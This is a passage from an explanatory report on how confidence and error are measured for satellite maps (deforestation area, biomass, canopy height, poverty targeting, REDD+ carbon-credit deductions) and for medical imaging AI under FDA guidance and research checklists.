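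Rare changes are hard to measure even with this method. In a hypothetical example from Olofsson and colleagues, a map shows 18,000 ha of deforestation in a region of 900,000 ha. About 640 checked points give an estimate of 21,158 ha, plus or minus 6,158 ha, or roughly 15,000 to 27,000 ha. The map's figure is inside that range, so the sample is not enough to show that the map is biased.

The interval is also valid only if the analysts label the points correctly. In the example with 125,000 ha of clearing, suppose they mislabel 2% of the cleared points and 2% of the uncleared points. These mistakes would add about 17,500 ha to the estimate and remove only 2,500 ha, because far more land is uncleared. The net error of 15,000 ha is as large as the stated margin. Olofsson and colleagues therefore advise having several analysts label the same points and assessing how their disagreements affect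 the estimate.

### Why per-pixel confidence does not give the error of a total

Many maps come with a probability for every pixel. If those probabilities are well calibrated for the region, adding them up gives an unbiased total. In the same example, the probabilities would be 80% for pixels marked as cleared and 5% for the others, and the sum would again be 125,000 ha.

The region contains about 11 million 30-metre pixels. If their errors were independent, they would almost entirely cancel, and the 95% margin would be only about 140 ha. The margin from the checked points is about 100 times as wide.

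The checked points give a wider margin because nobody knows the 80% and the 5% exactly. If the true rate of missed clearing is 6% instead of 5%, the total rises by 9,000 ha. That error affects all 10 million pixels equally, so adding more pixels doesn't reduce it. Similarly, conformal sets for single pixels may contain the right land-cover class 90% of the time without indicating how far off a regional total is.

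### Combining millions of map values with a few checked ones

Prediction-powered inference is a more general way to correct a map. It starts with the map's average and subtracts the map's average error at randomly chosen points:

estimate = map average − average of (map value − true value) at the checked points.

The map average uses millions of pixels, so it has almost no sampling error, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from the correction. If the map is good, its errors vary less from point to point than the true values do, so the corrected estimate is more precise than one based on the points alone.

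Suppose analysts check 1,000 points drawn at random from the whole region in the earlier example. On average, the map will wrongly mark 20 of them as cleared and miss clearing at 45. Its average error is (20 − 45)/1,000, or −2.5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 10% + 2.5% = 12.5%. The 95% margin is about 15,700 ha. With this method, analysts can also use the data to estimate how much weight to give the map. Here the best weight is 0.75, which reduces the margin to about 15,000 ha.

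Lu and colleagues tested the method on deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon between 2000 and 2015, using 1,386 checked points and a NASA forest map with 4.4 billion pixels. When they drew points separately from zones of stable forest, deforestation and other types of change, the combined estimate was as precise as one from 3,382 randomly drawn points without a map. All methods, including a simple pixel count, put the deforested share between 5% and 6%. The map therefore seems to have had little bias here, but the researchers needed the checked points to find that out.

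For estimating areas, prediction-powered inference has little advantage over the standard stratified estimator. The two gave about the same gain in the Amazon, and Lu and colleagues show mathematically that they nearly coincide when analysts draw the points at random from the whole region. Prediction-powered inference is more useful for questions that the standard estimator can't be used for, such as whether forest near rivers is more likely to be cleared. The Amazon map alone suggested a clear link between clearing and distance from rivers, but after correction the interval included zero, so there may be no link. The corrected estimate would therefore give much weaker support for a policy to protect riverbanks than the map alone.

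The gain also depends on the map's accuracy. In the Iowa simulation, each checked point was worth nearly six with a map that was 96% accurate, but only 1.2 with one that was 73% accurate. The checked points must not have been used to train the map, because its errors there would be unusually small.

### Errors that neighbouring pixels share

A biomass map estimates the weight of living trees in each pixel. Field crews usually measure trunk diameters in sample plots, and an equation converts these into tonnes. A model then learns to predict the tonnes from satellite data. If the equation overestimates one kind of tree by 10%, the map will tend to overestimate every pixel with those trees. In dense forest, the satellite signal may stop rising as trees grow, so the map underestimates a whole stretch of old forest. Haze can distort all the pixels in one image.

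These errors do not average out like independent ones. For an average over many pixels, a simple model with three sources of error is

variance = (independent error)² / (number of pixels) + (local error)² / (number of patches) + (map-wide error)².

A patch is an area whose pixels share the same local error. The table gives standard errors in tonnes per hectare for invented but plausible values.

| Source of error | One pixel | Parcel of 400 pixels in one patch | Region of 10 million pixels in 100 patches |
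|---|---|---|---|
| Independent in each pixel | 40 | 2 | about 0 |
| Shared within a patch | 25 | 25 | 2.5 |
| Shared across the map | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| All three combined | 48 | 27 | 10 |
| Combined, if wrongly treated as independent | 48 | 2.4 | 0.02 |

Assuming that errors are independent makes the estimated error about 11 times too small for the parcel and hundreds of times too small for the region.

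Landowners need the error for their own parcel, which they can't get from the error for a state or a single pixel. *From Pixels to Parcels* (2024) therefore estimates standard errors for the average biomass of individual forest stands and properties. Johnson had earlier tried this idea for New York State in *Uncertainty Estimates for Tax Parcels in WWE*, drawing 100 possible values for each pixel from its 95% conformal interval. Combining the pixels in each tax parcel gave 100 possible results for the parcel, and the spread of those results indicates the error. This works only if the draws for neighbouring pixels rise and fall together as much as their real errors do. If each pixel is drawn separately, the highs and lows cancel, and the parcel's estimated error is far too small.

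Map producers' labels can lead readers to miscalculate the error of a total. MRLC's *Science Tree Canopy Cover Standard Error* describes a US map that gives a "standard error" for each pixel, which is the standard deviation of the predictions from the model's many small decision trees. Those trees learn from the same data and can share the same mistake, so readers can't use these values to calculate the error of a county's total by assuming that pixels are independent. More detailed documentation can help, such as ESA's *End to End ECV Uncertainty Budget* (2025) for a global biomass map. It includes maps of coefficient errors that are interpolated across space, and an error in such a coefficient would affect neighbouring pixels in a similar way.

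For a large region, randomly placed field plots avoid much of the problem because they measure the map's total error, including errors that pixels share. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals ignore correlation between nearby places, but they expect this to matter little in many applications because the checked points are usually far apart. A single parcel rarely has enough plots, so its error has to be estimated from a model of how errors are related. Plots also can't reveal a mistake in the equation that converts trunk diameters into tonnes, because the plot values depend on the same equation.

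### From an error range to a payment

Countries and states can sell credits for reducing deforestation, at one credit per tonne of carbon dioxide. In November 2026, the Architecture for REDD+ Transactions (ART) issued Ghana 6.57 million credits under a standard called TREES. According to The Herald Ghana's *Ghana secures first forest carbon credit issuance, with US$43m in expected payments*, buyers were expected to pay $10 to $13 each for about four million of them.

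Version 2.0 of TREES deducts credits for uncertainty. As *REDD+ Uncertainty Training* explains, the seller must run at least 10,000 simulations. Each draws possible values for the uncertain inputs, such as the area cleared and the carbon per hectare, and recalculates the result. The spread of the results gives a 90% confidence interval. If *h* is half the width of that interval as a percentage of the estimate, the rule, also set out in *Monte Carlo Simulation Tools for REDD+ Uncertainty Estimates*, is

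deduction = 0.524 × *h* / 1.645, or about 0.32 × *h*.

Dividing the half-width by 1.645 gives the standard error. In a normal distribution, 30% of values lie more than 0.524 standard errors below the mean. So if *h* describes the error of the reduction and the estimate is unbiased, the true reduction has a 70% chance of exceeding the amount for which the seller gets credits.

Suppose clearing falls from 125,000 ha in one five-year period to 100,000 ha in the next, and each figure has a standard error of 7,500 ha. If the errors are independent, the 25,000 ha reduction has a standard error of about 10,600 ha. Its 90% interval extends 17,400 ha either way, so *h* is 70%. For the first period's clearing alone, *h* is only 10%, because the area is five times as large and its standard error is smaller.

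If each hectare of clearing releases 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the estimated reduction is 10 million tonnes. If we ignore uncertainty in the 400-tonne figure, the deduction is 22%, or 2.2 million credits, worth $22 million at $10 each. Using the 10% error of the area total instead would reduce the deduction to about 3%, so a buyer should ask which estimate the error percentage refers to.

The simulations must also reflect which errors are correlated. GFOI, a forest-monitoring initiative, quotes the UN climate panel's warning that the panel's simpler formula works only for errors that are fully correlated or uncorrelated. Suppose two forest types each emit 50 million tonnes, with a standard error of 10 million. The standard error of the total is 14 million if the errors are independent, 20 million if they are fully correlated, and 17 million if the correlation is 0.5. A simulation can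 handle partial correlation, but only if the analyst specifies it.

The Forest Carbon Partnership Facility (FCPF), run by the World Bank, sets its deductions in steps instead of with a formula. The table compares them with the deductions under TREES 2.0 for the same *h*.

| *h* | TREES 2.0 | FCPF |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 13% | 8% |
| 70% | 22% | 12% |
| 120% | 38% | 15% (the maximum) |

The FCPF's steps are easier to apply, but they create odd incentives. Reducing *h* from 61% to 59% saves four percentage points, or 400,000 credits in the example, but reducing it further to 31% saves nothing more. The choice between the two rules may soon matter less. FCPF's *Joint funds meeting agenda outline Paris 2026* (2026) reports that most of its programmes would prefer to move to TREES when the World Bank's funds close. ART has also revised TREES since version 2.0, as Rainforest Foundation's *TREES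 3.0* describes.

### What deductions reward, and what they miss

The main argument for deductions is that they give sellers a financial reason to measure better. In the example, checking four times as many points in both periods would halve *h* to 35%. Under TREES 2.0, the seller would gain about 1.1 million credits, worth $11 million. If the original estimates used 1,000 points each, this would take 6,000 extra points, which would cost only $600,000 even at $100 per point. *REDD+ Uncertainty Training* adds that under TREES, sellers can recover some of the credits deducted earlier if their cumulative uncertainty falls over a crediting period.

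However, the deduction depends only on the width of the interval, so it doesn't correct for a biased estimate. Suppose clearing stays at 125,000 ha in both periods, but cloudier images make the map miss more of it in the second. A pixel count might then show a fall from 125,000 to 100,000 ha, and the seller would claim 10 million tonnes for a reduction that never happened. If the seller also treated pixel errors as independent, *h* would be below 1% and the deduction about 0.2%. A seller who used checked points to measure a real reduction of the same size would have 22% deducted.

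Rules about methods can prevent this mistake. FCPF (2020) describes the use of area data from methods that provide a standard error, such as stratified sampling, and carbon data from field inventories. But sampling doesn't correct for a biased carbon equation or for analysts who systematically misread images. Leaving a source of error out of the simulations reduces the deduction, so auditors need to check which sources the seller included as well as the calculation.

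Another objection is that deductions are too harsh. Neeff (2021) points out that uncertainty is much lower for several programmes together than for each one alone, so deducting from each may understate what forests contribute. If a buyer holds credits from ten equal programmes, each with an *h* of 40% and independent errors, *h* for the combined reduction is only about 13%.

That argument holds only if overestimates and underestimates cancel, and the way credits are issued can prevent this. In *Inputs to the draft ART TREES 3.0 standard*, Schneider, Lauer and colleagues (2025) examine the baseline, which is the emissions expected without a programme. The draft set it at the average of the previous five years, which they found predicted the next five poorly. Suppose two states do nothing to protect their forests, and emissions happen to fall by a million tonnes in one and rise by a million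 in the other. The average error is zero, but the first state can sell a million credits, while the second sells none and owes nothing. States that expect a rise may not join.

Even a perfect map would leave this problem, because the baseline is a forecast of what would have happened without the programme. Schneider and colleagues also note a rule that works in the opposite direction, which stops the baseline from rising when a state renews its participation. But states that would lose from renewing can leave, so they recommend a minimum participation period to give errors more time to balance out.

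Independent checks are a more direct way to find bias. The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM), which sets quality rules for carbon credits, made such a check a condition for approving one type of TREES credit, issued for carbon that growing forests absorb. ICVCM's *M49 ART TREES v2.0 Removals 2026* (2026) requires the auditor's public report to compare key inputs, including at least the figures for how much carbon the forest absorbs, with other credible sources. If a seller's figure is twice those from other studies of similar forest, the auditor can ask why, even if its stated error range is narrow. The comparison is less useful if the other studies rely on the same field plots or the same equation.

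## When does a satellite map's own confidence mislead?

Some global maps include an uncertainty for every pixel, for people who need the value at one place rather than a regional total. These uncertainties can be too small across the whole map, or reasonable on average but wrong in regions with no training data.

### How a global height map gets its error bars

*A high-resolution canopy height model of the Earth* (Lang, Jetz and colleagues, 2022) maps tree height for the year 2020 in 10-metre pixels. GEDI, a NASA laser on the International Space Station, measures height, but only in spots about 25 m wide that will sample at most 4% of the land. It takes no measurements beyond 51.6° north or south. Sentinel-2 satellites photograph the whole land surface but can't measure height. The researchers paired 600 million laser spots with Sentinel-2 images and trained an ensemble of five networks to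 predict height from an image. Each network outputs a height and a variance.

To map a place, the software takes images from ten dates and gives each one to a randomly chosen network. It then averages the heights, weighting each by 1/variance. Suppose only two images are free of cloud. One gives 20 m with a standard deviation of 3 m, and the other gives 30 m with a standard deviation of 6 m. The weights are 80% and 20%, so the map shows 22 m. As in other deep ensembles that predict quantities, the variance is the sum of two parts:

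average of the two variances: 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 36 = 14.4

spread of the two heights: 0.8 × (20 − 22)² + 0.2 × (30 − 22)² = 16.

The total is 30.4, which gives a standard deviation of 5.5 m. The second part includes differences between the images, such as haze on one date, as well as disagreement between the networks, because each network processes a different image.

Lang and colleagues tested the map on laser spots from areas they had kept out of training. The root-mean-square error, a typical error size that gives large errors extra weight, was 6.0 m. Leaving out the most uncertain 20% of pixels reduced it to 5.2 m, so the uncertainty estimates are useful for ranking pixels by likely error. Their calibration was less reliable and varied between vegetation types, and the researchers suggest recalibrating for the region of interest. The laser heights are also estimates, with an expected error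 of 2.7 m according to Lang, Kalischek and colleagues (2021), in *Global canopy height regression and uncertainty estimation from GEDI LIDAR waveforms*.

The map did worse in a later test by Schrödter, Pauls and Gieseke (2026), *Canopy Tree Height Estimation Using Quantile Regression*, which compared it with about 49,000 laser measurements. The map's 90% intervals were 12.8 m wide on average but contained only 64% of the measured heights. Intervals from their own model were half as wide and contained 88%. The comparison somewhat favours their model, because it was trained on laser data processed in the same way as the test data.

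The model predicts percentiles directly. For the 95th percentile, the training loss is 0.95 per metre if the prediction is too low and 0.05 per metre if it is too high, so the network learns a height that only about 5% of trees should exceed. But for trees taller than 30 m, the true height fell within this upper limit in fewer than 70% of cases, even though the limits were well calibrated among pixels with similar predictions.

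Both results can be true at once. Suppose 1,000 pixels look alike and all get a 95% upper limit of 25 m. If 950 of them have trees shorter than that and 50 have 35-metre trees, the limit is exactly right for the group but too low for every pixel with tall trees. A conservation agency looking for tall forests, which store especially large amounts of carbon, therefore can't rely on the upper limit.

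### A more accurate map without error bars

Schrödter and colleagues knew of no other large-scale height map with uncertainty estimates. A newer global map, which Brandt, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *CHMv2*, describe, comes from the World Resources Institute and Meta. The release gives heights in whole metres and the date of each image, but no uncertainty layer. Compared with laser measurements from aircraft, its average error was 3.0 m, against 8.4 m for the map by Lang and colleagues. (The test data came from the same collection as some of its training data, which gives it an advantage.)

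The new map uses DINOv3, a foundation model, or large network that learns general features from unlabelled images before engineers adapt it to a task. Brandt and colleagues tested the accuracy of the map's height estimates and found that they are still too low for the tallest trees. They did not test whether the model can detect its own errors.

Users can add an interval themselves with conformal prediction. *Uncertainty quantification for probabilistic machine learning in earth observation using conformal prediction* (Singh, Moncrieff and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to satellite data. In the simplest version, an agency uses its own height measurements to find one margin for the whole map, such as 7 m either way. That margin is too wide for grassland and probably too narrow for old forest. As with medical images from new hospitals, the guarantee fails if the measurements come from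 a different kind of place from the one mapped.

### Places unlike the training data

Reference data often cluster where researchers can work easily. In *Predicting into unknown space?*, Meyer and Pebesma (2020) point to a global map of soil worms that included predictions for central Africa and north-east Asia, even though there were no training data from either region.

The usual uncertainty estimates can miss when a map makes predictions outside the range of its training data. Many environmental maps use a random forest, which averages hundreds of decision trees and can use the spread between them as its uncertainty estimate. If the highest training site is at 2,000 m, each tree treats a site at 4,000 m like one at 2,000 m, so neither the prediction nor the spread changes.

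Meyer and Pebesma therefore define an area of applicability, the part of a map where the model's cross-validation error should hold on average. Cross-validation divides the labelled data into groups, or folds, and tests the model on each fold after training it on the others. The method works as follows:

1. Put all the model's inputs, such as rainfall and temperature, on a common scale and multiply each by its importance in the model.
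2. Measure the distance between a new place and the training point with the most similar inputs. Divide it by the average distance between training points to get the dissimilarity index.
3. Calculate the same index for every training point, using only training points from other folds as neighbours.
4. Find the value that 95% of the training points stay below. Any place with a higher index is outside the area of applicability.

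If a place is 1.2 units from the nearest training point and the average distance is 2.0, its index is 0.6. In the main example, a simulated map of Europe with 50 training points, the threshold was 0.59, so this place would be just outside the area. On a variable that ran from 0 to 1, the cross-validation error was 0.08, close to the true error of 0.07 inside the area but far below the true error of 0.38 outside it. The index had a correlation of 0.71 with the size of the error, while the spread between trees followed a different pattern.

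The example was favourable because the researchers had calculated the variable from climate data, so unfamiliar climates caused most of the errors. They expect a weaker link between the index and the errors in real maps, where the inputs often explain less of the mapped variable. The index also can't distinguish two forests that look alike to a satellite but hold different amounts of wood. Predictions for unfamiliar places may still be good. For example, the height map by Lang and colleagues had smaller errors north of the laser's range than within it, probably because trees in the north are shorter.

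The exact boundary is partly a convention. *waywiser* (2023), which describes a software package, reports a threshold equal to the upper quartile of the training points' index plus 1.5 times the interquartile range, which differs from the threshold in the method's 2021 version. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) adds a count of the training points similar to each place, because a single odd training point can otherwise make a place look familiar.

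### The dispute over test points

The area of applicability depends on the cross-validation error, and researchers disagree about how to measure that error when the data are clustered.

In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (2020), Ploton, Mortier and colleagues trained a random forest to predict biomass in central Africa from satellite images, climate and terrain. They used inventory data on 11.8 million trees, combined into about 60,000 one-kilometre pixels. The table shows how the result depended on the choice of test pixels. R² is the share of the variation in biomass that the model explains.

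| Test pixels | R² | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.53 | 19% |
| In separate geographic clusters | 0.14 | 26% |
| More than 100 km from any training pixel | about 0 | about the same as for a constant |

Always predicting the average biomass gave an error of 28%. Neighbouring forests have similar biomass, so a model can do well on a random test pixel by effectively copying nearby pixels. A model given only each pixel's coordinates did about as well as the one given satellite and climate data.

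Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, replied that testing on separate clusters has no theoretical basis as a measure of a map's accuracy. They agreed that ordinary cross-validation is deficient when the data are clustered. They proposed using a probability sample, in which every place in the mapped region has a known chance of selection, as in the previous section's area estimates.

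The two sides are largely answering different questions. Suppose 60% of a region lies close to existing plots, where the root-mean-square error is 50 tonnes per hectare, and the other 40% lies far away, where the error is 80. Testing on random pixels from the existing plots would give 50, and testing on distant clusters would give 80. A probability sample of the whole region would give about 64, which is the right figure for the map as a whole.

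Ploton and colleagues show that their model had learned little that would help in a forest without nearby plots. Their result doesn't give the average error across a whole map, which also includes places near plots. A probability sample does, but it requires visits to remote places, and the average error for a region can be low even if the map fails in part of it. A government that wants to use the map in an unsurveyed province needs the error for that province.

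### Who a poverty map leaves out

Governments have used satellite-based poverty maps to choose areas for social assistance in Togo, Malawi and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In *Beyond Point Predictions*, Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable such maps are for these decisions. Their model uses satellite images to predict the average household wealth of a neighbourhood in Africa, on a scale from 0 (owning none of the listed assets) to 100 (owning all of them).

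The model explained 75% of the variation in wealth, which is near the best published results. But half of its 90% intervals were wider than 28.7 points. An interval of that width around the average runs from 18 to 47, roughly from homes with basic floors and few possessions to homes with televisions and refrigerators. The model's original intervals contained the true value only 79.5% of the time. Conformal prediction raised this to 90% by widening every interval by the same margin.

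The researchers then used the model to decide which neighbourhoods were below a poverty line of 20 points. With intervals, a neighbourhood counts as above or below the line only if its whole interval is on that side. Otherwise, someone has to survey it.

| Method | Poor neighbourhoods wrongly classed as above the line | Other neighbourhoods wrongly classed as below it | Decided without a survey |
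|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 20.1% | 13.3% | 100% |
| Standard conformal intervals | 0.9% | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| Separate calibration for each kind of error | 5.0% | 5.0% | 69.3% |

A programme that used only the point estimate would therefore deny aid to one in five poor neighbourhoods. The method in the last row calibrates the lower limit on poor neighbourhoods and the upper limit on the others, so it can hold each error rate at a chosen 5% without making the intervals wider than necessary. The selective risk is higher, at about 7%, because all the errors fall among the 69.3% of neighbourhoods that the model decides.

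In simulations for 17 countries, combining this method with surveys delivered more aid per poor neighbourhood than surveying everyone or giving to everyone. But the simulated budget was just enough to survey every neighbourhood once, so a full survey left no money for aid. If the budget were ten times as large, a full survey would use only a tenth of it, and the advantage over surveying everyone would shrink.

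Errors also differ between urban and rural areas. In *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023) found that, in ten countries, maps ranked places by wealth much better across the whole country than within its urban areas, its rural areas or both. Much of the maps' apparent accuracy comes from distinguishing towns from villages, which are usually poorer.

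A simulation used satellite maps to target aid at the poorest 20% of places. In eight countries, rural areas tended to receive too little, by one to five percentage points. One reason is that models pull extreme predictions towards the average, which makes poor villages look richer than they are. In the Philippines and the United States, where wealth depends less on living in a town, targeting based on the maps gave rural areas too much aid and missed some of the urban poor.

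Training labels can add to the problem. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps Using Mobile Phone and Satellite Data* (Algama, Chandana and colleagues, 2026) ranked 13,985 small administrative areas in Sri Lanka. The correlation between predicted and actual ranks was 0.76 in rural areas and 0.52 in urban ones. Every area labelled poor in the training data was rural, so the model had no examples of urban poverty.

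The results also depended on how the researchers chose the test areas. The model found 87% of the poorest quarter of areas when they chose test areas at random and 83% when they held out whole districts. When they held out whole provinces, it found 94% in the wealthy Western Province but only 46% in the Northern Province, which had suffered in the civil war.

The 5% limit in the African study doesn't remove these differences, because it is an average over all poor neighbourhoods. If 90% of them are rural and the model wrongly excludes 1% of those, it could wrongly exclude 41% of the urban ones and still meet the limit. Pettersson and colleagues suggest calibrating separately for such groups but have not tested it. Separate calibration would require reliable information about which places are urban. When Aiken and colleagues tried to correct their maps using urban and rural labels predicted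 from satellite images, the allocation of aid did not improve in most countries.

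## What do doctors, safety engineers and map users require before they trust a stated confidence?

The law requires companies to make safe medical devices and vehicles, but most of the detailed demands about confidence come from guidance, voluntary standards and expert checklists. Medical regulators mainly want to know how precisely a manufacturer has measured a model's average accuracy, while safety engineers want to know under which conditions a whole vehicle or robot is safe. Map users want to know the error in a measured quantity.

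### Rules and guidance for software that reads scans

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended to analyse medical images as a medical device. Some software that supports clinicians' decisions is exempt, but the exemption doesn't cover image analysis, according to Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*.

FDA's most detailed advice on the subject is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft issued that January. It is not binding, and FDA uses "should" in it for recommendations, not requirements. The draft was still not final in October 2026, when *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that finishing it was among the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months. Some duties the draft mentions are already law, such as the requirement that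 manufacturers report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions.

The FDA's draft guidance recommends a confidence interval for every performance figure, and separate results by sex, age, ethnicity, hospital and type of scanner. In a hypothetical example from the draft, software screens electrocardiograms for a heart condition and finds 4,200 of 5,000 cases, a sensitivity of 84% with a 95% confidence interval of 82.9% to 85%. The software passes because the manufacturer had set a target in advance that the lower limit must be at least 75%. If it had found 42 of 50 cases, the sensitivity would also be 84%, but the lower limit would be about 71% and the software would fail.

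The interval does not measure a particular patient's risk. The invented software gives one of three messages: the disease is present, the disease is unlikely, or the recording is too poor to use. Of the 17,400 patients it clears, 800 (4.6%) have the disease. That average could combine patients with a 1% risk and patients with a 20% risk, who would all get the same message.

The FDA asks manufacturers to explain how they calibrated a model's output and chose its thresholds, and to provide information on the uncertainty of the outputs. It also suggests measuring how much the outputs vary when the same patient is tested again. Such tests can reveal an unstable model, but they can't detect an error the model makes every time, because software that misses the same hidden tumour on five images in a row is still perfectly repeatable.

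The draft's advice on image-quality filters is more useful for deferral. A filter may discard images that are hard to diagnose rather than poor in quality, which makes the software look better than it is. Suppose an app rejects 200 of 1,000 skin photographs and classifies 760 of the other 800 correctly, for an accuracy of 95% on the photographs it accepts. FDA recommends also calculating the worst case, which counts every rejected photograph as wrong and here gives 76%. A hospital could examine a deferral gate similarly, by checking how many cases it defers and what kind they are.

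FDA also warns that intervals are too narrow if the analysis ignores the similarity between images of the same patient. Suppose 50 patients supply 20 images each, and errors on images of the same patient have a correlation of 0.5. By a standard formula, the 1,000 images give only as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 95, independent images. Neighbouring pixels on a map cause the same problem.

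Software that helps a doctor decide usually needs to be tested with doctors using it, as well as on its own. FDA describes reader studies, which compare doctors' performance with and without the software, as the usual main evidence for such imaging devices. Testing the model alone would miss results like that of the chest X-ray experiment described earlier, where accurate software did not make the radiologists more accurate on average.

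A model can also get worse after its release. FDA encourages manufacturers to watch for changes in scanners, patients and users' behaviour. But it generally does not require a monitoring plan for a device cleared as equivalent to an existing one, unless the rules for that type of device call for it. If a device needs full approval, FDA can make a plan a condition of approval.

Under FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can describe future changes in a plan and, once the agency has authorised it, make them without a new application. In principle, such a plan could cover resetting a threshold at each new hospital, which would have helped with the chest X-ray network whose threshold failed at Stanford.

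Chat-style models have no equivalent guidance yet. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper outlines stricter scrutiny for devices that are more clinically important or more autonomous, and a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on physician training. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, so it sets no requirements for the confidence a chat-style model states.

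Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy. Article 13 requires their instructions to state this level and the known circumstances that could affect it. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties to AI in many medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028 at the latest. Neither article requires a confidence estimate for each patient, so a manufacturer could comply with both by declaring average accuracy and known limits.

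### Certainty about an average and certainty about one patient

Testing a model on more patients gives a more precise estimate of its average performance, but does not make its result for the next patient more reliable. Suppose a model outlines tumours with an average Dice coefficient of 0.85 and a standard deviation between patients of 0.10. The 95% interval for the average is about 0.83 to 0.87 after 100 scans, and about 0.848 to 0.852 after 10,000. But if the scores follow a bell curve, about one patient in six still gets an outline that scores below 0.75.

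André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, studied the first kind of uncertainty. They used results from 12 segmentation tasks and 12 classification tasks, with 19 models per task. For each model and task, they fitted a smooth distribution to the real results and treated it as the truth. They then drew as many as 10,000 artificial test sets of a given size from it, calculated a confidence interval from each, and counted how many intervals contained the true value.

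Classification needs far more patients than segmentation for an interval of the same width. An interval 0.1 wide, such as 0.80 to 0.90, typically took about 50 cases for segmentation and 250 for classification. Halving the width took about 250 cases for the average Dice coefficient and 1,000 for balanced accuracy. André and colleagues suggest that classification needs more because each patient adds only one right or wrong answer, while a segmentation outline combines information from many voxels.

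Published studies often test too few cases to support precise claims. The median test set in segmentation papers at a leading 2023 conference had 62 cases, which would typically give a confidence interval about 0.09 wide. A 0.02 improvement over an earlier model could easily be due to chance, although researchers can compare two models more precisely by testing both on the same scans.

How researchers calculate the interval also matters. The most robust method was the percentile bootstrap, which redraws the test cases with replacement thousands of times, recalculates the result each time and takes the middle 95% of the results. But with only ten scans, its 95% intervals for the average Dice coefficient contained the true value less than 90% of the time, while a classical formula based on Student's *t* distribution reached 92.5%. A popular refinement of the bootstrap worked well for averages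 but failed badly for medians, where its intervals contained the true value less often as the test set grew.

André and colleagues write that the FDA requires confidence intervals, but its 2025 draft only recommends them. They also drew their artificial test sets from the same distribution that defined the true performance, so even a reliable interval of this kind does not describe performance at a hospital with different patients or scanners.

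In a 2023 comment in *Nature Medicine*, Banerji and colleagues argued that clinical AI tools must convey their uncertainty for each patient. A model can give each patient a different number, but one outcome is not enough to check that number. A 2% risk of cancer means that about two in 100 patients the model groups together have cancer. Another model with access to a patient's age and family history might put that same person in a group with a 10% risk, and both models could be well calibrated. Conformal prediction does not solve this, because its guarantee is also an average over patients.

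Checklists for researchers are less demanding. *PRIME 2.0* (Kagiyama, Tokodi and colleagues, 2025) presents one for AI studies of heart imaging, developed through several rounds of anonymous feedback from an expert panel. Researchers using it should state what each output represents and, where applicable, document an estimate of its uncertainty. The checklist is meant for research papers and places no legal duty on manufacturers.

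Fan (2025) argues in *Position Paper* that clinicians need more than a single confidence number because they have to know where the uncertainty comes from. A surgeon might want to know whether the model had seen too few similar patients or whether the scan contained an artefact. Fan also suggests that patients need a different explanation than doctors do, one that conveys the risk without causing unnecessary alarm.

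Tonekaboni and colleagues (2019) interviewed intensive care and emergency medicine staff, who similarly regarded a model's certainty as a kind of explanation that complements its prediction. Such views are a useful guide to what clinicians will read, but not to what improves their decisions. The FDA recommends testing explanations with the intended users because badly designed explanations can mislead them, as some did in the study of blood-cell images.

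### When experts disagree about the right answer

In medicine, a model's confidence is often tested against the opinions of several experts. Combining those opinions by majority vote can penalise a model whose confidence matches the experts' level of agreement. Suppose six out of ten experts see a sign of disease in each of 100 images, and a model gives each image a probability of 60%. The majority vote labels all 100 images positive, so the model seems underconfident by 40 percentage points, while a model that gave 100% every time would seem perfectly calibrated.

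Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, recommend keeping the disagreement in the score. If six of ten experts call an image positive, it counts as 0.6 of a positive case and 0.4 of a negative one. Writing *p* for this positive share, their version of the AUROC is

soft AUROC = sum of *p*(higher image) × (1 − *p*(lower image)) over all pairs / (sum of *p* × sum of (1 − *p*)),

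where "higher" and "lower" refer to the order of the model's scores. For three images with shares of 1, 0.6 and 0, a model that ranks them in that order gets (0.4 + 1 + 0.6) / (1.6 × 1.4), or 0.89. No order can do better, because the middle image is partly positive and partly negative. With majority labels, the same model would score a perfect 1.

The researchers compared four image networks on nine tasks involving skin lesions and chest X-rays. Keeping the annotators' disagreement lowered the scores and often changed which network came first. For collapsed lungs on one set of X-rays, the R² between ordinary and soft AUROC was only 0.465, though this is a rough figure because it is based on four networks. (The table gives it for the VinDr dataset, but the text attributes it to CheXpert.) The soft scores ranked the networks more consistently when the researchers resampled the annotations.

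The share of experts who see a disease is not the probability that the patient has it, because all the experts may misread an image in the same way. Biopsies and follow-up are usually better references, but they aren't perfect either. Lionetti and colleagues cite a study of 60 melanoma cases in which specialists who examined the tissue agreed with a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

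Errors in the reference matter most when the acceptable error rate is low. If a gate wrongly clears 0.1% of scans, and the reference labels are wrong for another 1% of the scans it clears, its error rate will appear to be about 1.1%. That is far above the 0.2% limit in the mammogram example, and testing more scans will not correct this. The FDA therefore recommends that manufacturers describe the uncertainty of their reference and measure how much clinicians disagree with one another and with themselves. Kagiyama and colleagues prefer the term "reference standard" to "ground truth" for the same reason.

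### Vehicles and robots: known limits and a fallback

Standards for automated vehicles focus on the conditions in which the whole system can fail, because a confidence score for detected objects is no help when a blinded camera detects nothing. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when no part is broken, such as glare that hides a stopped car. Engineers who follow it look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, then improve the design or restrict where the vehicle may drive. They also have to search for dangerous situations nobody has anticipated, and keep watching for them after release.

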